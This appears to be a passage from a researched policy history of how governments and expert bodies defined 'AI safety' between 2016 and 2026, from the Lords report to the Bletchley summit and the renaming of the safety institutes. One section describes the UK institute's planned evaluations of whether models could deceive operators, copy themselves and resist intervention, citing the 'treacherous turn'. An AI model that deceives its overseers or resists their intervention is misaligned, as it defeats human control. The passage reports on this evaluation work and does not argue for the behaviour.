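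The Lords report has a chapter on risks, which covers legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, but no chapter or section devoted to safety. The peers asked the Law Commission to clarify who would be liable if an AI system malfunctioned. This is a question about safety in the accident sense, though they did not call it that. They also wanted research funders to make applicants show that they had considered how others might misuse their work. They opposed AI-specific regulation for the time being, proposed five ethical principles instead, and called for a global summit to agree on norms for developing and using AI.

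Researchers on existential risk gave different evidence, but it was less alarming than a reader of the peers' summary might expect. *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) had input from three of Beard's colleagues at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two researchers elsewhere. It began with the benefits of AI and argued that the committee should care about who received them as well as how large they were. The second section answered the committee's question about ethics by discussing the possibility that future advances would pose a catastrophic risk. The third discussed what governments could do and acknowledged that intervention might make the problem worse as well as better.

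When the peers called the fears out of kilter with reality, they were comparing them with the machines of 2018. Beard's second section was about machines that did not yet exist, so the limits of existing ones could not refute it. To answer it, the peers would have had to explain why such machines were impossible, or why Britain could safely wait. They might reasonably have left the fears out of their report on the grounds that they had been asked to advise on current policy, but that would not have justified calling the fears unrealistic.

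Eight members of the committee had also heard about more ambitious plans when they visited DeepMind in September 2017. They learned that the company wanted to build the first general-purpose learning machine able to adapt to any task. The note of the visit records that nobody could fully comprehend what future systems might be able to do, and that DeepMind was concerned premature regulation could hold back research. Two months later, six members met the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Sarah Dillon, who studied stories about AI there, told them to worry less about malevolent machines than about incompetent ones or, as Bostrom might also have said, ones whose values were not sufficiently aligned with society's.

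Bostrom gave evidence too, but The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, said he did not go into the risks when he appeared as a witness, although his institute's written evidence explicitly discussed long-term AI safety. The think tank urged the Lords to accept the institute's offer to help with policy. If its account is right, neither Bostrom, the best-known advocate of the extinction argument, nor the peers took the opportunity to raise that argument at the hearing.

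Two cross-party groups in the British Parliament held a joint meeting on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?", with Bostrom, the existential risk researcher Shahar Avin, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the White House group. *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* (APPG for Future Generations, 2017) dates the meeting to July 2017, but Bryson's account of what appears to be the same meeting is from July 2018. Bryson (2018) told the politicians that the best way to think about AI was as many sudden jumps in technology that can add up to effectively gradual change. On that view, a government would have time to adapt as AI improved, whereas a sudden intelligence explosion would leave it very little.

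Opinion in the Lords has since become more divided. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a debate by calling the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). Less than eight years earlier, a committee of the same House had called that fear out of kilter with reality. Fairfax was speaking for himself and not for the House, and a campaign group, ControlAI, had helped to prepare his speech.

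### A footnote in Brussels

The European Commission asked 52 experts, including people from companies, universities and campaign organisations, to write ethics guidelines for AI. The group published a draft in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019.

The draft had ten requirements for trustworthy AI, including separate ones for safety and robustness. Safety meant that a system should work as intended without harming people, resources or the environment. In the final text, the group reduced the list to seven and combined the two as "technical robustness and safety", which also covered resistance to attack, plans for when something goes wrong, and accuracy. Both versions used the accident sense, and the final one added security.

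Long-term risk appeared elsewhere, in a list of critical concerns alongside secret identification of people, scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons. The draft's main text gave examples of possible long-term concerns, including conscious machines and AGI that improves itself without supervision, and described them as speculative and probably very unlikely, but potentially very harmful. The final text still mentioned long-term concerns and called for regular assessments of them, but it moved the examples to a footnote, which added that many people considered them unrealistic.

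Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, described the dispute behind this section in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* the day the final guidelines appeared. He and another member had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. By his account, members close to industry wanted a more positive document, and the group removed the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" and referred to critical concerns instead. He called the result short-sighted, deliberately vague and an example of "ethics washing", the use of ethical debate to postpone or avoid regulation. He also complained that the guidelines ignored long-term risks.

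This account comes from someone who lost the argument, and its last complaint is exaggerated, since the guidelines did mention such risks. Metzinger also thought the guidelines were the best available in the world. But the changes between the two versions are consistent with his account. People who worried about self-improving AGI could still cite the final text, which didn't require companies to do anything.

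### California and the OECD

In August 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting the 23 Asilomar principles, introduced by Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the state assembly. Because the principles cover existential risk, California was the first body discussed here to formally endorse the sense of "safety" that concerns human extinction. The resolution was nonbinding, and a legislator could have voted for it while thinking only about driverless cars.

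In May 2019, the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted principles on AI, the first that so many governments had agreed on. The principles call for systems to be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their lifetime and to pose no unreasonable safety risks in normal use or foreseeable misuse. This wording resembles the Asilomar principle titled "Safety", but the OECD's principles have no counterpart to the Asilomar principles on existential risk and self-improvement, and they do not mention superintelligence. Like "unacceptable" in the engineering definition, "unreasonable" does not specify how much risk is too much, so each government can decide for itself.

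| Document | What "safety" meant | Who supplied the ideas | Superintelligence | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | preventing accidents, chiefly with physical equipment | workshop speakers, public comments | "little impact on current policy" | mature safety engineering, monitoring of milestones, research |
| Commons report, October 2016 | checking that systems work as intended | witnesses to the committee | not a main concern | a standing commission |
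| Lords report, April 2018 | malfunction and misuse, with no section on safety | witnesses, visits to companies and universities | "out of kilter with reality" | ethical principles, existing regulators, a global summit |
| California resolution, August 2018 | both accidents and extinction | Future of Life Institute's conference | covered by the principles | support for the Asilomar principles |
| Hurd and Kelly, September 2018 | measurable safety of products | three hearings, meetings with experts | left out, as only narrow AI was covered | research money, standards before new rules |
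| EU draft, December 2018 | avoiding harm to people, resources and the environment | group of 52 experts | examples in the main text | ten requirements |
| US executive order, February 2019 | safe testing and reliable systems | the White House | not discussed | research, standards, fewer barriers |
| EU guidelines, April 2019 | accidents and resistance to attack | the same 52 experts | examples in a footnote | seven requirements, regular assessment of long-term concerns |
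| OECD principles, May 2019 | no unreasonable risk in use or foreseeable misuse | expert group, member governments | not discussed | management of risk throughout a system's life |

People worried about extinction had the most success where they helped to write the text. The Future of Life Institute had organised the conference that produced the principles California endorsed. Jaan Tallinn, who had supported the institute's Puerto Rico conference, was a member of the European group. In Washington and Westminster, researchers such as Bostrom and Beard only gave evidence, and officials or peers decided how much of it to use. The American research plan is a partial exception, since government staff put long-term safety into it themselves, but the plan guided research and did not regulate companies.

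## Whether the usage of 2018 shaped later policy

Most governments that wrote about safety in 2018 meant accidents, and the House of Lords committee had set aside the fear of superintelligence. In November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with loss of control over advanced systems as one of its two main subjects. People had warned about such systems for years, but the order of events doesn't show that their warnings shaped the policy. Showing influence would require tracing how their ideas reached policymakers and explaining why those policymakers would otherwise have acted differently.

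The ideas could have influenced later policy in three ways. Researchers could have taken them into government and advisory bodies, new institutions could have kept supplying them, and the phrase "AI safety" could have led officials to group certain problems together.

### Researchers and think tanks

Jason Matheny is a clear example of a researcher who moved into government. Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in 2019, and later oversaw policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House. By 2023 Matheny was running the RAND Corporation, a larger think tank, and recommending to a House committee that the government license work on advanced AI. Politico's October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes this career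 and several like it. Remco Zwetsloot, who in 2019 had criticised the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse, was by then running the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI specialists in Senate offices and federal agencies.

These careers are good evidence of access to policymakers but weaker evidence of influence on policy. The White House may have hired Matheny for his knowledge of national security, and it might have adopted the same policies on someone else's advice.

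CSET is the best-documented institution. Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about extinction that had also funded OpenAI and MIRI, gave it 55 million dollars before its launch and another 42 million in 2021. CSET's experts have testified to Congress about existential risk. Yet CSET has explained AI safety to officials much as an engineer would, defining it as research into the causes of "unintended behavior in machine learning systems" and into tools that make such systems reliable. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), quotes this definition, which is close to the accident sense of 2016.

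Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and national defence. Matheny was a member, and so was Andrew Moore, who had spoken at the White House's safety workshop in Pittsburgh. But the chairman was Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. Seth Baum had named him that year as a possible example of politically motivated doubt about superintelligence. People from the earlier debate could therefore join an official body, but because the commission's subject was national security, it is poor evidence that either the accident sense or the extinction sense of "AI safety" shaped policy.

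### From taskforce to safety institute

In April 2023 the British government created the AI Foundation Model Taskforce to evaluate the most advanced AI models. It renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the second day of the summit. Only the third name contained the word "safety". The government had evidently decided that it wanted such a team before it settled on a name, which counts against the idea that the phrase "AI safety" itself produced the policy.

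The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, acknowledged that nobody had agreed on a definition of AI safety. It proposed the prevention of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental and whether physical, psychological or economic. This would cover everything from a driverless car crash to a lost job. But the agenda was much narrower and concentrated on two risks:

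- *misuse*, such as help with biological or cyber attacks
- *loss of control* over advanced systems that people would want to share their values and intentions

The British government included bias, misinformation and mass automation in its definition of safety, but it left them to existing international and national processes rather than the summit, writing that those processes were the best place to deal with them. Governments that used a narrower definition had also left such harms to others. In 2016, for example, the White House left job losses to a separate working group.

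The institute's remit was wider than the summit's. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans to evaluate misuse, the strength of models' safeguards, loss of control, and effects on society, including discrimination and psychological harm. For loss of control, the institute would test whether models could deceive human operators, copy themselves without help and adapt when people tried to intervene. It might also track how well AI systems could be used to create more powerful ones.

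This list is better evidence of influence than the institute's name, because it closely matches Omohundro's drives, Bostrom's "treacherous turn" and Good's intelligence explosion. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, quoted Good's remark that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", which the peers of 2018 had found little reason to do.

Some of the institute's people also came from the same tradition. David Krueger, who had long worried about extinction, became a founding research director. According to Krueger, the other research director, Yarin Gal, used the label "AI safety researcher" but not "AI existential safety researcher". The ambiguity of "AI safety" may therefore have helped people with different concerns work in one organisation, though two people's labels are weak evidence.

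### The summit the Lords had asked for

In 2018 the Lords called for a global summit on AI, and Britain held one five years later. That sequence does not by itself show that the call led to the summit.

However, the two proposals had different subjects. Parliament had appointed the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of AI, and the peers wanted countries to agree on norms for developing and using it. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, the notice announcing their report, put ethics at the centre of the plan. The government's reply that June pointed to three bodies that would deal with the opportunities of AI, including a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, according to Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018). UK Parliament's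 *No room for Government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) shows that another Lords committee was still writing about "ethical AI" when it reviewed progress that December. The Bletchley agenda owed more to the evidence the peers had set aside than to their conclusions.

Even a closer resemblance would not prove that one summit led to the other. Events between 2018 and 2023 may have prompted the later one instead. Governments also often seek leadership on a new subject by holding international summits, so two groups of British politicians could easily have thought of one independently.

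A memo in which officials cited the Lords' recommendation would be good evidence of a connection between it and the summit. In its introduction to the summit, the government credited related work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere, but not the Lords committee. This omission is only weak evidence against a connection, because ministers don't always say where they got an idea.

### ChatGPT as the rival explanation

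Donelan gave a different cause in the same foreword. She called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that surprised the United States in 1957. By this explanation, governments acted because they saw a machine do things they had not expected, and would have acted whatever researchers had called the problem in 2018.

The timing supports Donelan. The phrase "AI safety" and the argument about extinction had both been in public use since at least 2015, and no government had founded an institute to test advanced models. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Britain had its taskforce within five months. The phrase and the argument can't by themselves explain that change, because both had been around for years. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee of 2018, also noticed a difference, remarking in the House of Lords'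 *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) that accounts of AI were swinging back and forth even more than during his committee's inquiry.

The arrival of ChatGPT better explains why governments acted in 2023 than what they chose to do. A chatbot that invents facts or writes a student's essay gives a minister no obvious reason to test whether an AI system can copy itself or resist intervention. Those tests came from earlier research. Most plausibly, ChatGPT made ministers want to act quickly, and researchers who had spent years on advanced AI could offer them a ready list of dangers and a plan for investigating them.

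The two explanations also overlap, because a funder concerned about advanced AI helped pay for the company whose product surprised the ministers. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in 2017 to support work on AI safety.

Comparing governments could help to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of ties to researchers worried about extinction. ChatGPT was news almost everywhere, but some governments had much closer ties to these researchers than others did. If the ties mattered, those governments should have set up AI safety institutes sooner and been more willing to include loss of control over AI in their work.

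### A community that recruits and studies

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the ideas spread among researchers before they reached officials. They treat the field as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities:

- web forums and career advice
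- forecasts about AI
- safety research
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues found that several overlapping groups had merged into one community. Some members came from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. Others came from longtermism, which stresses the interests of future generations, or from the study of existential risk. Ahmed and colleagues use an imaginary student to show how the community sustains itself. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. The student then decides on a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading safety papers on the same forums. Recruits attracted by the community's beliefs go on to produce research and forecasts that support those beliefs.

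Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the spread of members through companies, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input" into debates about AI. But people can contribute to a debate without influencing policy, and the four activities the researchers studied mostly take place inside the community. Studying these activities can show how members come to agree with one another, but not whether ministers listened to them. The researchers also chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so they can't say whether that community recruits and spreads its ideas in much the same way.

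The definition also depends on which activities are studied. Ahmed and colleagues found people who were generally interested in preventing long-term catastrophes, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched academic databases and found mostly work on accidents. Both results can be right, because people who enter prize competitions on AI risk and people who publish on noisy data may use the same name for different work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* likewise describes how researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual world outside the universities.

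Ahmed and colleagues place the breakthrough in 2022, four years after the debate this report covers, and attribute it partly to the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for research, media and other projects. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, yet official interest rose sharply the following year. The grants may have prepared people and organisations to take advantage of that interest, but new money from FTX can't explain the rise.

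### Did philanthropists buy influence?

Politico made a more direct accusation in its investigation. Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of Horizon fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies should need licences to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

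Critics made two complaints. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows might help write laws that affected both. The second complaint was the charge of distraction again, which is most plausible in Congress. Deborah Raji, who had criticised the narrowness of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought attention to existential dangers would steer legislators away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, added that Congress might deal with AI only once.

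Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursued no particular policy, did not select applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct them to particular offices. Horizon also told the Washington Examiner, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, that host organisations decide what its fellows work on. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that many of its grantees did not share its concerns. But until at least August 2022, an Open Philanthropy document said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity, so the document weakens Zwetsloot's reply but does not refute it.

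Raji and Levine disagreed about who would gain from licences. Raji expected them to protect the largest companies, while Levine thought they would burden those companies and help smaller competitors. Who gains depends on who needs a licence. Suppose a licence costs 10 million dollars. If every AI developer needs one, a large company can easily afford it, but a start-up may close. If the law requires one only for models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train, a start-up whose models cost less pays nothing. Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the companies said to benefit, opposed licensing because it looked "like picking winners".

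Fortune (2023) summarised the investigation by writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" across Washington. That overstates the secrecy, because Horizon listed its fellows and their workplaces on its website, though the foundation's role in creating Horizon was much less well known. It also assumes the influence. A Senate office that accepts a free AI specialist gets advice it would otherwise lack, and both supporters and critics told Politico that Congress had too few such people. Showing that the money changed a law would require finding a provision that a senator adopted on a fellow's advice and would otherwise have left out.

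Senator Mitt Romney said that expert testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". One of the witnesses was Jeff Alstott of RAND, which had received more than 15 million dollars from Open Philanthropy that spring. Romney's remark is evidence that the testimony mattered to at least one senator, though "underscored" suggests that he was already afraid.

### "Safety" becomes "security"

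On 5 February 2025, Roel Dobbe wrote that safety had become "the central value" in the main efforts to govern AI. Nine days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The new name would reflect its focus on weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Kyle (2025) again presented the new name as a better description of the institute's work in a letter to the chair of a Commons committee ten days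 later.

These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 plans, which included evaluations of discrimination and biased outputs. Either the institute had given those evaluations little attention or the government was dropping them. The announcement also didn't mention loss of control, but this doesn't show that the institute had stopped studying it.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses "safety" only in the old name. In it, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign rules. But he also told it to keep making voluntary agreements with AI companies and testing their models for dangers such as help with cyber attacks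 or chemical weapons.

Observers interpreted the announcement in opposite ways. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Each is partly right, because the testing continued but the department limited it to "demonstrable" risks, which could exclude the dangers hardest to demonstrate in advance. Will Hurd and Robin Kelly's advice in 2018 had the same weakness, because they recommended agreeing on a way to measure safety before making new rules.

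Both governments kept their teams and much of the testing after removing "safety" from the institutions' names, which suggests that the institutions did not depend on the word. Work on misuse, which Brundage and colleagues had placed outside AI safety, survived best.

Some politicians kept the older usage. In the House of Lords debate of January 2026, recorded in *AI Systems Risks*, a speaker who feared extinction asked for Britain to resume its leadership in "AI safety".

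### What the term should cover

Scholars were also arguing about which harms "AI safety" should cover. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in *Science* in 2023 that companies use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, justice and democracy. They argued, in a passage that Fearnley and Habli quote, that making advanced AI safe "means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too".

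Harding and Kirk-Giannini took a similar view and defined AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They compared this with two narrower definitions. One limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and so leaves out much of the work on bias and privacy. The other treats the field as a branch of safety engineering and leaves out theoretical work, such as Bostrom's argument about intelligence and goals, because that work doesn't use engineering methods.

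They judged each definition by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm in practice. A philosophical paper on why machines might seek power and software that detects unusual data have almost nothing in common except that both are meant to prevent harm. They argued that definitions matter in practice because they affect who gets grants and whom officials consult. If a committee on "AI safety" invites only experts on catastrophe, it may never hear about a cheap way to make hiring software fairer.

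Harding and Kirk-Giannini also distinguish how people define "AI safety" when asked from the meaning that guides their behaviour. Many researchers would agree that AI safety is about preventing harm but still treat bias as marginal. The British government did this openly at Bletchley, where it adopted a definition that included every kind of harm but limited the agenda to two kinds.

Others think the broad meaning makes the term useless. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained that the declaration signed at Bletchley stretched safety to include human rights, development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the American agency responsible for preventing injuries at work also had to stop discrimination and retrain people who lost their jobs. This is a good argument against giving one agency every task, but a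 field of research can be broader than any agency. Medicine, for example, includes both broken legs and depression, which hospitals treat in separate departments.

Even with their broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much work on power and legitimacy from AI safety. They also note that safety research generally assumes people agree on which outcomes are harmful and can measure them. The part of the COMPAS dispute that concerned what fairness required would therefore remain outside AI safety.

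### One tradition that grew, or two that merged?

Fearnley and Habli explain how the term came to cover so much, without trying to settle what it ought to cover. They use "concept creep", a theory about words for harm that the psychologist Nick Haslam proposed in 2016. Such words can spread to new kinds of harm or to milder ones. In the 1970s psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child. The word later spread to adults in offices and messages online, and to single or unintended acts.

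Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has come to cover both new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and extinction, and milder harm. Researchers began to count emotional distress and dependence on chatbots as safety problems, for example. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this change to the technology, because a chatbot that holds long personal conversations can affect its users in ways that older control systems could not.

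They see both advantages and costs in the wider meaning. In some industries a company must present a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If safety can mean many things, the company has to specify which harms it has considered, and to whom. But a vague meaning also makes it easier to present an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

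The theory depends on where the measurement starts. Suppose a firm with 100 employees merges with one that has 60. Someone who looks only at the first firm's records will conclude that it grew by 60 per cent, although neither firm hired anyone. Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, partly because many scholars regard AI safety as an extension of it. Historical evidence is needed to establish whether AI safety began that way.

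The record fits a merger of two meanings better than it fits engineers gradually stretching their word from crashes to human extinction. Another group, already worried about extinction, spread the phrase "AI safety" around 2015, and documents such as the Asilomar principles put the two meanings side by side. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase itself. The fear is older still. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about the "dominance of the machine".

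Concept creep better explains why "AI safety" came to include bias and emotional harm. In 2016 the White House and Amodei and colleagues treated fairness as separate from safety, but by 2023 the British institute planned to evaluate both discrimination and psychological effects. According to Dobbe, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 went further and listed both bias and loss of control under malfunctions. It also included risks to jobs, privacy and the environment.

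A few weeks later the British government announced that its institute would not focus on bias. Fearnley and Habli's theory is about how meanings expand, and they mention the institute's change of name without discussing it as a possible reversal. But a government can also narrow a term's meaning when it wants a smaller task.
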